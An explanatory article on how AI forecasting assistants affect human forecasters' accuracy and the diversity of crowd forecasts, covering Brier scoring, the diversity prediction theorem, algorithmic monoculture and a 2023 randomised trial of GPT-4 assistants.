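# Do AI assistants make human forecasters more accurate or more alike?

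## How forecasts are scored, and why disagreement can help a group

Judgmental forecasting is the practice of estimating the probabilities of future events by weighing the evidence, usually because no statistical model covers the case. Typical subjects are elections, wars, company decisions, epidemics and new technologies. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, forecasters have also been able to consult a language model, which is software trained on very large amounts of text that answers questions in ordinary prose. Many now do, and many of them use the same few models. This may make each forecaster more accurate, but it may also make their forecasts more alike, and a group whose members think alike loses the benefit of varied views. Arithmetic can partly show when this loss occurs and how large it is.

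### Questions, scores and forecasters

A forecasting question must be written so that its answer can't be disputed. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes an event question as one with a rule for deciding the outcome and a date on which the rule applies. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples from a 2025 tournament. One was whether Haley Stevens would announce a run for the US Senate in Michigan before May 1, 2025, which she did. The others were whether Greenland's government would set a date for an independence referendum before July 1, and whether the chat company Discord would announce plans to go public by then, neither of which happened.

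A forecaster answers each question with a probability, such as 0.7 for 70%. Once the outcome is known, the scorer records 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, then squares the difference between that number and the forecast. The Brier score is the average of these squares over a set of questions, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

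Because the score squares the gap, a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting the probability she believes. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Suppose she believes an event is 70% likely. If she reports 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. Reporting certainty would raise it to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25. If the event's chance is truly 70%, 0.21 is the lowest penalty anyone could expect, so even a good forecaster won't average zero on questions that are really uncertain.

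For this reason, a Brier score means little unless you know which questions were forecast. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) scored forecasts on 568 yes/no questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The site's combined forecast scored 0.084. Three older language models, which were given only each question's title and background, scored between 0.161 and 0.183. Some of the questions had closed before the models' training ended, so the training data may have included the answers. When Spiro removed the questions whose answers seemed to have leaked, the site's score rose to 0.100 and the models' scores rose to between 0.212 and 0.248. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, only slightly worse than the worst model.

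The Metaculus figure is for a crowd forecast, which combines many people's forecasts into one, usually by taking the mean or the median. Metaculus uses a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Individual forecasters differ a good deal in skill, and those who ranked at the top of past tournaments for accuracy are called superforecasters.

Language models have two roles in forecasting. An AI assistant is a model that a person consults before making their own forecast. The person may accept its number, dispute it, or use the model only to look up facts. An AI forecaster is a system that produces the probability without a person. In the systems that Aitchison and colleagues tested, software gathers evidence on the question, then a language model uses it to estimate a probability. Because the same model can give different numbers on different runs, the researchers ran each system three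 times per question and averaged the results. They write that the best such systems are approaching superforecasters in accuracy. That makes an AI forecaster's output attractive as advice, and anyone who uses it to make their own forecast is using the system as an assistant.

### The crowd's error is the average error minus the spread

Why combine forecasts at all, instead of finding the best forecaster and listening to her? Part of the answer is an identity that takes a few lines to prove. Call one person's forecast x, the mean of everyone's forecasts m, and the outcome y. The person's miss splits into two parts, the distance from the person to the crowd and the distance from the crowd to the outcome:

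x − y = (x − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(x − y)² = (x − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(x − m)(m − y)

Now average over all the people. In the last term (m − y) is the same for everyone, and the deviations (x − m) add up to zero, because that is what it is to be the mean. The last term disappears, and what remains, after moving one piece across, is

(m − y)² = average of (x − y)² − average of (x − m)²

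The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread, which is the variance of the forecasts around the crowd's mean. This is true regardless of who the forecasters are, whether they are independent, or how good they are.

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this identity for groups of neural networks and called the spread "ambiguity". They wanted to formalize the intuition that a million identical networks hold no more information than one. The social scientist Scott Page brought the identity to a wider public and named it the Diversity Prediction Theorem. In *Making the Difference* (2007), he illustrated it with seven published predictions of the first twelve picks in the 2005 draft in American professional football. The seven squared errors ranged from 75 to 235 and averaged 137.3. Subtracting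 the spread of 102.9 gives the squared error of the averaged prediction, 34.4, which is less than half that of the best expert. A crowd will always do at least as well as its average member, though Page cautions that it will not always beat its best one.

Suppose four people give an event probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01, 0.09, 0.25 and 0.49, which average 0.21. The crowd's mean forecast is 0.6, so its squared error is 0.4², or 0.16. The difference between 0.21 and 0.16 is 0.05, which equals the spread of the four forecasts.

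The guarantee depends on pairing squared error with the plain mean. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) points out that the result no longer holds if squared error is paired with a different way of combining forecasts, such as the median. For example, if three people forecast 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 and the event happens, the median forecast of 0.4 has a squared error of 0.36, while the average individual error is about 0.24. The median's main advantage is that a few extreme forecasts cannot move it far, but a crowd that uses it is not guaranteed to beat its average member.

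More disagreement reduces the crowd's error if individual errors do not grow with it, as Krogh and Vedelsby note. Page comes close to dropping this condition when he writes that diversity matters just as much as individual ability. The two terms do count equally in the identity, but both come from the same set of forecasts, so nobody can adjust them independently. Suppose two people give forecasts of 0.5 and 0.7 for an event that happens. If they move apart to 0.3 and 0.9, the spread rises from 0.01 to 0.09, but the average error rises by the same amount, from 0.17 to 0.25. The crowd's forecast stays at 0.6, so its error does not change.

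They also noticed that the spread, unlike the error, can be measured before anyone knows the outcome. Since the crowd's error cannot be negative, the average individual error is always at least as large as the spread. A group that disagrees widely must therefore contain some poor forecasts. But a group in close agreement may be accurate, or everyone in it may be wrong by about the same amount. If an organisation's analysts converge after they all start using an AI assistant, the organisation can't tell from that alone whether their forecasts improved.

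### When everyone moves toward the same AI

The four people now each see an AI assistant's forecast and move their own halfway toward it. The assistant's forecast is 0.8 in one case and 0.55 in the other.

| | Individual forecasts | Average individual error | Spread | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Halfway to an AI forecast of 0.8 | 0.85, 0.75, 0.65, 0.55 | 0.1025 | 0.0125 | 0.09 |
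| Halfway to an AI forecast of 0.55 | 0.725, 0.625, 0.525, 0.425 | 0.193 | 0.0125 | 0.181 |

When everyone moves halfway toward the AI's forecast, the distance between any two people's forecasts halves and the spread falls to a quarter of what it was, whatever the AI's forecast is. Homogenization, meaning a fall in the spread because many people draw on one source, is therefore the same in both cases. With the AI at 0.8, it does no harm because the average error falls by much more than the spread. With the AI at 0.55, the average error still falls, from 0.21 to 0.193, but the spread falls by more, so the crowd's forecast is worse than it was without help.

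The AI's forecast of 0.55 has an error of 0.2025, slightly lower than the average person's (0.21) but clearly higher than the unaided crowd's (0.16). An assistant whose error falls between those two can help the people who use it while hurting the group. AI assistants can therefore make individual forecasters both more accurate and more alike, and the group may end up better or worse off.

Two of the four people, those who began at 0.9 and 0.7, did worse on this question after listening to the AI. But if the four trade places from one question to the next, so that each is sometimes at 0.9 and sometimes at 0.3, each person's Brier score will improve over the year. Each would be right to say that the assistant helps them, and only someone who tracks the crowd forecast would see that it became less accurate.

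In the example, any AI forecast between about 0.51 and 0.60 lowers the average individual error and raises the crowd's. Near the bottom of that range, the AI is a worse forecaster than the average person. People still gain from moving toward its forecast for the same reason that crowds work, since each person is averaging their own view with a second opinion.

Over many questions the boundary shifts in the AI's favour. Write C for the unaided crowd's Brier score, A for the AI's, and D for the average squared gap between the crowd's forecast and the AI's. If everyone moves halfway, the new crowd forecast lies midway between the old one and the AI's, and the identity, applied to that pair, gives a new score of

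½C + ½A − ¼D

This is lower than C whenever A − C is less than half of D. So an AI that is somewhat worse than the crowd can still improve the crowd's forecast, provided the two often disagree and the AI is right often enough when they do. If people replace their own forecasts with the AI's, this benefit disappears, and the crowd improves only if the AI is the better forecaster.

In Spiro's results for questions without suspected leaks, the best of the three models scored 0.212 and the Metaculus crowd 0.100, a difference of 0.112. Moving the crowd's forecasts halfway toward the model's would have helped only if the average squared gap between them exceeded 0.224, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 47 percentage points. The move would probably have made the crowd less accurate. Current systems are much stronger than those models, and moving halfway toward a system that matches the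 crowd's score would help if the two disagreed at all.

### Where the spread comes from

So far we have treated the spread as a single number, but people disagree for different reasons, and an assistant's effect depends on which source of disagreement it removes.

Some of the spread reflects private information, something relevant that one forecaster knows and the others do not. Imagine that a Michigan reporter had heard in the spring of 2025 that Haley Stevens was hiring campaign staff, and put the chance of an announcement at 0.9 while everyone else was near 0.5. If the reporter lowers her forecast to 0.7 after consulting an AI assistant that lacks this information, the group loses some of its most useful evidence. If she instead tells the others what she knows, they all move toward 0.9 and everyone benefits, even though the spread collapses. This kind of spread is worth protecting only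 because it reflects information the other forecasters lack.

Even a plain average wastes information of this sort. Suppose 50% is a sensible starting point for some event, and three people each hold an independent piece of evidence that would justify going to 70%. Each piece multiplies the odds by 7/3, so a person who held all three should forecast about 93%, but the average of the three forecasts is still 70%. If all three people had read the same article instead, 70% would be correct. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) uses a statistical model of groups with partly overlapping information to work out how far to push an average away from 50%, a correction that forecasters call extremizing. The right amount depends on the overlap. A shared AI assistant increases the overlap because everyone now has whatever it supplied, so a correction that suited a crowd before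 it had AI may be too strong afterwards.

Forecasters also disagree because they have different biases, or consistent leanings in one direction. One person habitually expects change, while another expects things to stay as they are. Opposing biases cancel in the average, so it would be a mistake to replace them with a single shared bias. Removing the biases is better still, and *Partial Information Framework* (2015) proposes doing this before combining the forecasts. *Collected Notes on Aldrich-McKelvey Scaling* (2023), drawing on research by Ville Satopää and colleagues, notes that taking the mean is effective against noise but does not necessarily reduce bias.

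An AI assistant might give its users a common bias. For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), researchers compared a good assistant with a deliberately bad one, which they instructed to ignore base rates (how often similar events have happened before), start from an extreme position, and appear objective throughout. An ordinary assistant with a milder version of the same fault would pass it to all its users at once, and their errors would begin to lean in the same direction instead of varying.

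The rest of the disagreement is noise, which is variation that reflects no information about the outcome. A forecaster might misread a deadline, answer late at night, or say 0.7 when they would have said 0.6 on another day. Noise widens the spread without helping the crowd. Suppose each of four people adds independent random error with a variance of 0.04 to their forecasts. On average, the individual error rises by 0.04 and the spread by 0.03, so the crowd's error rises by the difference, 0.01. Averaging removes three quarters of the added error, but the crowd would still be more accurate without the noise. If an assistant only caught misread deadlines and arithmetic slips, its users' forecasts would become more alike and the crowd would become slightly more accurate.

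Satopää and colleagues developed the bias-information-noise model to estimate these contributions separately. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) applies it to versions of a language model trained with different scoring rules. The version trained on the Brier score improved mostly by using more information, with little change in noise. For a version trained on a logarithmic score, a comparatively large part of the gain came from lower noise. Two others improved on bias and information but lost some of that gain to added noise. The Brier score alone would not have shown these differences. Similarly, if a study finds that people with AI assistants scored better and their forecasts varied less, it still matters whether their forecasts became less noisy or they stopped using information that only they had.

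### How many independent forecasters a crowd is worth

The identity describes one set of forecasts on one question. To see what happens as a crowd grows, it helps to treat errors statistically. Suppose k forecasters each make errors with variance s², and that the errors of any two of them have correlation r. (Error correlation is the degree to which two forecasters miss on the same questions and in the same direction.) The variance of the sum of their errors contains k terms of size s² and k(k − 1) terms of size rs², one for each ordered pair. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

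s² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If r is zero this is s²/k, and every new member helps. If r is one it is s², and a thousand people are no better than one. For the cases between, one can ask how many fully independent forecasters would produce an average just as reliable. The answer is the effective number of forecasters:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

As k grows, this number approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Error correlation r | 5 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 100 forecasters | Ceiling, 1/r |
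|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The formula goes back to Clemen and Winkler (1985), who called the resulting upper bounds "remarkably low" in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*. At a correlation of 0.3, expanding a group from ten people to a hundred adds the equivalent of about half an independent forecaster. The bottom row is also realistic, since Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured a correlation of about 0.7 among copies of one language model.

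Human experts had reasons to make similar errors long before language models existed. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) quote an earlier list by Robert Winkler: experts share training and experience, they may see the same data, and they "may use similar aids", such as statistical procedures. In Broomell and Budescu's own mathematical model, two judges agree more closely when the clues they rely on overlap in content and when they give those clues similar weights. An AI assistant that many people consult can create both conditions by giving them the same facts and suggesting how much each fact should count.

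In a stylised case, a hundred people have fully independent errors with variance 0.04, and an AI has an error variance of 0.02. Everyone moves their forecast halfway toward the AI's. Each person's error variance falls from 0.04 to 0.015, but a quarter of the AI's error variance is now in every forecast, and averaging cannot remove it because the error is the same each time. The correlation between any two people's errors rises from zero to one third, and the effective number of forecasters falls from 100 to about 3. The error variance of the crowd's average forecast rises nearly thirteenfold, from 0.0004 to 0.0051. No real crowd starts out fully independent. A crowd whose members already share many errors loses less, and it may gain if the AI's errors differ from theirs.

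The effective number can fall even when the crowd's forecast improves. Suppose ten forecasters' errors have a common part with variance 0.02 and a purely random part, different for each person, also with variance 0.02. The correlation is 0.5 and the effective number is 1.8. If an assistant halves the variance of the random part, the correlation rises to 0.67 and the effective number drops to 1.4, but the variance of the crowd's error falls from 0.022 to 0.021. The effective number measures how much a group gains from averaging, relative to its own members, and that gain is smaller when the members make less random error.

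Error correlations on yes/no questions also need careful interpretation because every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Suppose two people who never communicate forecast a long series of fair coin tosses, each answering about 50% with independent random variation of around ten percentage points. Their judgments vary independently, but their errors correlate at 0.96 because nearly all of each error comes from the coin's outcome. Real questions are less random than coin tosses, but some of their uncertainty is also irreducible, and it raises the error correlation between any two forecasters, human or AI. A raw correlation of 0.5 or 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret alone. It becomes informative when compared with another figure from the same questions, such as the correlation among people who answered them without an AI assistant.

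## The main views and where they part

People who study forecasting hold at least four views on how AI assistants will affect it. They disagree partly about the facts and partly about whose accuracy matters. Someone who wants individuals to forecast better can accept a loss of variety that would worry someone who relies on the crowd's combined forecast.

### A cheap aid for any forecaster

A forecaster has to gather facts, fit them together, keep her estimates consistent and turn a hunch into a number. Most people do some of these tasks badly, and which ones varies from person to person. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Philipp Schoenegger, the psychologist Philip Tetlock (whose research made superforecasters known) and their co-authors argue that conversation with a language model is well suited to these varied weaknesses. Earlier hybrid systems combined people's forecasts with the output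 of statistical models, but people couldn't talk to those models. A chat assistant can give one person a missing fact, criticise another's reasoning and draft a complete forecast for someone else.

They also suggest that an assistant can help even if its own predictions are poor. Part of the benefit may come from discussing numbers and uncertainty, which makes the user think the question through. Xu and colleagues caution that the trial behind this suggestion did not isolate the cause of the gain.

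Earlier studies of jobs such as customer support and programming found that AI help mostly improved the work of the weakest workers, who could replace their own output with something better. Schoenegger and his co-authors expected the same in forecasting. But skilled people could benefit more, since they may be better at spotting a model's mistakes and using only what is sound. After their trial, Schoenegger and his co-authors concluded that the benefit may be fairly even across skill levels. If so, the assistant is worth giving to both experts and novices, at a small fraction of the cost of a human assistant.

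Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, defends a similar position for the most skilled forecasters. It summarizes this position in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* as "Superforecasters plus AI, not one or the other". Warren Hatch, who heads the company, expects machines to do very well where data are plentiful and conditions stable. But in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, he names geopolitics and emerging technology as harder cases, because the data are sparse and finding the right question is often half the work. He credits superforecasters' accuracy to the combined judgment of a diverse, trained group. The company has a commercial interest in this view, although it is also building its own AI tools. Its argument also depends on the group remaining diverse once every member consults an AI.

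### Many errors become one

Spiro doubts that diversity would survive. He calls the danger "epistemic monoculture", by analogy with farms that plant a single crop variety and do well until a disease attacks it. The danger is real only if language models have systematic biases, models from different companies share them, and people absorb them into their own forecasts. If the biases differed between companies, people could restore variety by switching providers. If all three conditions hold, a crowd of thousands has no more independent views than there are distinct models, and perhaps barely more than one.

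Forecasters have always influenced one another, but Spiro thinks AI advisers do so in a new way because so many people can privately consult the same authoritative source at any time. People in an open discussion can at least notice that they are all repeating the same colleague, but when each person consults the AI alone, their agreement can look like independent confirmation.

Spiro also argues that models pick up human biases from their training text. A forecaster with a mistaken view might reconsider after talking to a colleague who disagrees, but a model that has learned the same mistake will confirm it. But if people already share the models' biases, their errors were correlated before they had AI, and the crowd has less independence to lose. The harm would then be that common mistakes last longer. Spiro describes the monoculture as "built but not yet activated", since he found no clear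 sign that Metaculus forecasters had absorbed the models' biases.

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, worry that as an AI's users make more similar choices, each may become more accurate while the group loses knowledge that only some members had. They propose personalising the AI's advice so that it differs between users.

Most warnings about monoculture concern rare shocks. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can do harm in ordinary conditions, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or with an algorithm available to both. The evaluators make independent errors, but if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking.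 The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

If both firms use the algorithm and it ranks a strong candidate too low, both overlook her, whereas a separate evaluator might have noticed her. Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine a committee with two posts to fill. It ranks the candidates and hires the top one. It can then hire the runner-up, or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh. Under conditions that hold in several standard models of ranking, meeting again leads to a better second hire on average, although the committee is no more accurate on the second day.

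A small example in one of those models, the Mallows model, shows how firms can end up worse off. Three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A human evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 1.241 | 1.229 |
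| Firm uses the algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it, and each ends up with 1.236, when it could have had 1.241 if neither had adopted it. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road can make every driver's journey longer.

The loss is small, about 4% in one of the paper's examples. The paper proves that, under its conditions, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that produces the paradox. But if the algorithm is much more accurate than the evaluators, sharing it does no harm. In another standard model, sharing makes no difference, and with some patterns of error a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival.

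Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) showed in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, even in the worst case, firms making their own choices achieve at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement. This holds for any number of firms and sources of advice, provided that, for any two candidates, the advice is at least as likely to rank them correctly as incorrectly. The guarantee weakens as advice becomes systematically biased, the fault Spiro attributes to language models.

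The hiring model only partly fits forecasting. Firms compete for the same candidates, so one firm's use of the algorithm affects which candidates the other can hire, and both would do better if they agreed to stop using it. A forecaster's Brier score does not get worse when someone else consults an assistant. The loss falls on people who rely on the crowd forecast, so forecasters have even less reason than firms to avoid using one.

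### The human part may be temporary

The blogger Scott Alexander expects AI forecasters to make the human contribution largely unnecessary. In July 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, he thought the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best people and, because the AIs were still improving steadily, expected them to be well ahead within a year. By November, in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), he judged that the best AI forecasters equalled or beat top human performance on traditional questions, with ordinary chatbots about six months behind. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported in December that a team of professionals finished ahead of the best bots in the latest Metaculus comparison, by a margin that chance could easily explain.

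Alexander's case also depends on cost. A team of superforecasters takes weeks and charges thousands of dollars. He asked one company's AI forecaster whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, and it gave a probability of 7% within five minutes, for $8. Another company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%. Alexander took the agreement as a good sign. If Spiro is right, agreement between two AI systems is weak evidence, because both may make the same mistake. The superforecaster's answer adds stronger evidence, provided she reached it without an AI.

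Alexander does not regard convergence as a fault, since good forecasters should agree more as they approach the best available probability. He accepts that some companies' or governments' systems may keep a bias, but he expects prediction markets, where traders bet on outcomes, to correct it because AI agents with better forecasts would take money from the others. That could correct a bias that only some agents have, but if every agent had the same bias, none would see a reason to bet against it.

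Some forecasters have come to accept this view. Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he put less weight on human judgment. He argues that people often rely on judgment because the full analysis would take too long, whereas an AI can base nearly every step on historical frequencies and detailed research. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks the remaining question is how much human supervision AI forecasters need.

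Schoenegger and his co-authors accept that their case for assistants may not always hold, and they cite chess as a precedent. Before 1994, people played better than computers. For about the next ten years, a person working with a computer could still improve its play. After 2004, computers were much stronger than people. If forecasting follows the same course, human-machine teams will perform best only for a time.

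The chess analogy is limited because both players can see the whole board, while a forecaster may know something that no AI has access to. Forecasting also has a ceiling that chess lacks, because some events are partly a matter of chance. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, because people are already close to that ceiling. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, disagrees, but he has found no decisive refutation and expects the answer to be clear within two years.

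Even if AI forecasters become more accurate than people, human forecasts could still be useful, because averaging a forecast with a somewhat less accurate one can improve it if the two often disagree. Human forecasts stop improving the average if the AI's are far more accurate, or if the two become nearly identical, which is more likely when people consult the AI before forecasting.

In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the economist Tim Harford (2026) compares handing over a forecast to AI to having a language model write an essay. However good the result, the person misses the thinking that goes into it, a loss that accuracy scores don't measure.

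### Whether people judge before or after they see the AI

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the usual procedure, in which an AI recommends an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. This works well only if the person can tell when the AI is right. People often can't, so they reject good advice (underreliance) and accept bad advice (overreliance). They may also lose skill if they always have an answer in front of them, which would make them worse at deciding whether to accept it.

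One proposal is for a person and an AI to each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands. If they disagree, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie. Nobody has to evaluate advice, so people only need to be good at the original task. The procedure beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets in the main comparison, which covered tasks such as medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, but not forecasting world events. It requires a second person's time whenever the first person and the AI disagree, and the tiebreaker is of little use if people do little better than chance on their own.

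This procedure produces yes/no decisions. As a simple equivalent for probabilities, analysts can each record a forecast before opening the assistant. The organisation then has both the unaided crowd forecast and the AI's, and can decide how much weight to give each. If the analysts consult the AI first, the organisation can't recover what they would have forecast alone.

Having people and the AI judge separately prevents the AI from influencing people, but it can't make their errors independent. If a person and a model have learned from the same misleading reports, they may agree on a wrong answer, which would then be accepted without consulting anyone else.

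### The facts in dispute

The most basic dispute is whether assistants make individuals more accurate. The case for assistants depends on their doing so, and so does Kleinberg and Raghavan's paradox, in which firms adopt the algorithm because each does better with it.

Whether users' forecasts converge may depend on how they use the assistant. If they ask it about gaps in their own knowledge, much of the variety in their forecasts could remain. If they all ask for a probability and move toward it, the spread will shrink.

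Spiro's warning also holds only if different AI models make similar errors. Aitchison and colleagues found that many leading models give highly correlated forecasts, but that adding a less similar model improved the combined forecast. A group that spread its questions across less similar models might therefore keep some variety.

Hatch and Alexander disagree most directly about whether people still add information to a strong AI forecast. If people do, it matters a great deal whether they give their own view before the AI influences it. Otherwise, a group loses little by letting the AI answer alone.

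It also matters whether people can tell good advice from bad. If they can, even a flawed assistant is useful, because they will take its good suggestions and ignore the rest. If they can't, a more accurate AI will still help those who defer to it, but everyone who defers to the same model will also adopt its remaining mistakes.

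## What the randomised experiments found

People who choose to consult an AI assistant may differ from people who don't, so comparing the two groups reveals little about the assistant's effect. Researchers can avoid this problem by assigning assistants at random. Very few have done this for forecasts of world events, and the main trial dates from November 2023, so the model it used is now three years old.

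Attempts to combine human and machine forecasts predate chatbots. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, ran a Hybrid Forecasting Competition. SAGE, a system that came out of the competition, combined people's forecasts with those of statistical models, such as ones that project a series from its past values. *AI-Augmented Predictions* reports that SAGE beat a baseline that used only human forecasts. In a related project, Human Forest, forecasters picked their own sets of comparable past events, looked up how often the outcome had occurred, and outperformed statistical models. These results suggest that machine output can improve a combined forecast, but they don't show what happens when each person revises their own forecast after talking to a machine.

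### The assistant trial of 2023

On November 21, 2023, Schoenegger and his co-authors asked 1,152 people on Prolific, a website where researchers find paid volunteers, to forecast six numbers that would become public at the end of December: the level of a US index of transport shares, the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe by sea in December, the computing rate of the Bitcoin network, the number of commercial flights worldwide on December 31, the number of new AI papers on a preprint site in December, and the dollar-ruble exchange rate. Everyone earned $5, and accurate forecasters had a chance of another $100.

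Each person received one of three chat assistants at random. Two ran on GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. It had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023. For one group, the researchers told the model to act as a superforecaster by starting with how often similar things have happened, adjusting for current facts, weighing the arguments on both sides and giving a number with a range. For the other, they gave it the deliberately biased instructions described earlier. The control group got DaVinci-003, a much weaker model, with instructions to give no forecasts.

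All three assistants looked the same on screen. Participants had to use theirs at least once, and beyond that could use it as much as they liked. The researchers excluded anyone who never used their assistant or who failed an attention check, leaving 991 people.

Since the six answers came in different units, the researchers measured how far each forecast was from the true number, limited the influence of extreme errors, and divided the result by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. The average scaled error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 for people with the superforecasting assistant and 0.64 for people with the biased one. The improvements of 24% and 28% are both very unlikely to be due to chance, but the small difference between the two assistants could easily be.

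The estimated gains were almost identical for the stronger and weaker halves of the sample, but this is poor evidence about experts. The researchers judged skill from people's answers to three yes/no questions and their guesses about what others would answer. One question was whether an earthquake of magnitude 5 or more would strike anywhere on Earth in the next six weeks. The half they classed as skilled did not do reliably better on the main questions, so the two halves may have differed very little in skill.

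The gains also did not differ reliably between hard and easy questions. Only two questions counted as hard, the ones on migrants and Bitcoin, which some of the control group had rated most difficult.

### How one Bitcoin question distorted the averages

The Bitcoin question asked for the network's hash rate, the number of guesses per second its computers make at the puzzles that secure the currency. The answer was in the hundreds of millions, measured in trillions of guesses per second. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin, which was then in the tens of thousands of dollars, and given an answer thousands of times too small.

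The biased assistant pushed people toward extreme figures, which happened to help on this question. The median forecast among its users was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and much closer to the correct answer. Among users of the superforecasting assistant, this question accounted for half the total error. When the researchers removed it, the superforecasting assistant did better than the biased one, as they had originally expected. The average error was then 0.40 with the superforecasting assistant, 0.47 with the biased one and 0.67 for the control group.

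The researchers had not planned this analysis before seeing the data, but their reason for it is convincing. An assistant should not get credit for good advice when its exaggerations offset a confusion about units.

The table shows each assistant's own answer when the researchers gave it only the question, followed by the average errors of the people in each group.

| Question | Superforecasting assistant's answer | Biased assistant's answer | Error, control group | Error with superforecasting assistant | Error with biased assistant |
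|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport shares | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Dollar–ruble rate | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

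The superforecasting assistant's own answers were closer to the truth than the biased assistant's on all six questions, yet its users did worse than the biased assistant's users on three of them. On the hash rate, its answer was about half the true figure, which was still far closer than its users' median answer. Either the users didn't ask it, or they didn't believe it, or it gave them a different answer in conversation.

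### A better average and a worse crowd

To see whether the assistants harmed the group, the researchers took medians within each group for each question and averaged them over the questions.

| | Control group | Superforecasting assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average individual error, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Crowd error, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
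| Average individual error, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd error, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

The biased assistant seems to produce the most accurate crowd forecast across all six questions combined, but again only because of Bitcoin. On the other five, its users' average error was about 30% lower than the control group's, but their crowd error was nearly twice as high.

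The four-person example earlier showed how this can happen when an AI is a little better than the average person but worse than the crowd. The biased assistant was probably in that position. All six of its answers were too high, so the people who moved toward them would have erred in the same direction, and a median can't cancel an error that most of the group shares. The published paper calls this assistant "noisy", but "biased" is more accurate because its errors all ran in one direction.

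By contrast, users of the superforecasting assistant had a slightly lower crowd error on the five questions than the control group, but the difference could be due to chance.

The crowd results point in opposite directions with and without the Bitcoin question, and Schoenegger and his co-authors describe themselves as "largely agnostic" about the overall effect. They do reject the worry that AI assistance consistently makes crowd forecasts worse. That is a fair reading of their data, but the arithmetic implied harm only from an assistant that is sufficiently worse than the crowd, and the results on the five questions fit that pattern.

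The paper introduces the crowd figures as the accuracy of each group's median forecast, but its description of the calculation could also mean the median of the individual errors. If the true number is 100 and three people forecast 60, 100 and 140, the median forecast is exactly right, but the median error is 40. The median forecast's error is never larger than the median error, because at least half the group is always at least as far off as the median forecast.

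If the figures are medians of individual errors, the biased assistant made the typical user less accurate, and average accuracy improved only because fewer people gave wildly wrong answers. In that case, we can't draw a definite conclusion from the trial about the crowd's accuracy. The trial therefore suggests, but does not establish, that an assistant can make individuals more accurate on average while making the crowd less accurate.

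The researchers did not report the spread of the forecasts. If the crowd figures do describe median forecasts, the gap between the crowd's error and the average individual error gives a rough clue. On the five questions, the crowd's error was lower by 0.52 in the control group, 0.29 with the superforecasting assistant and 0.19 with the biased one. These gaps would equal the spread if the researchers had used squared errors and means. With absolute errors and medians, they only hint that forecasts became more alike. Some of the change was surely a loss of wild guesses, which is a desirable kind of convergence.

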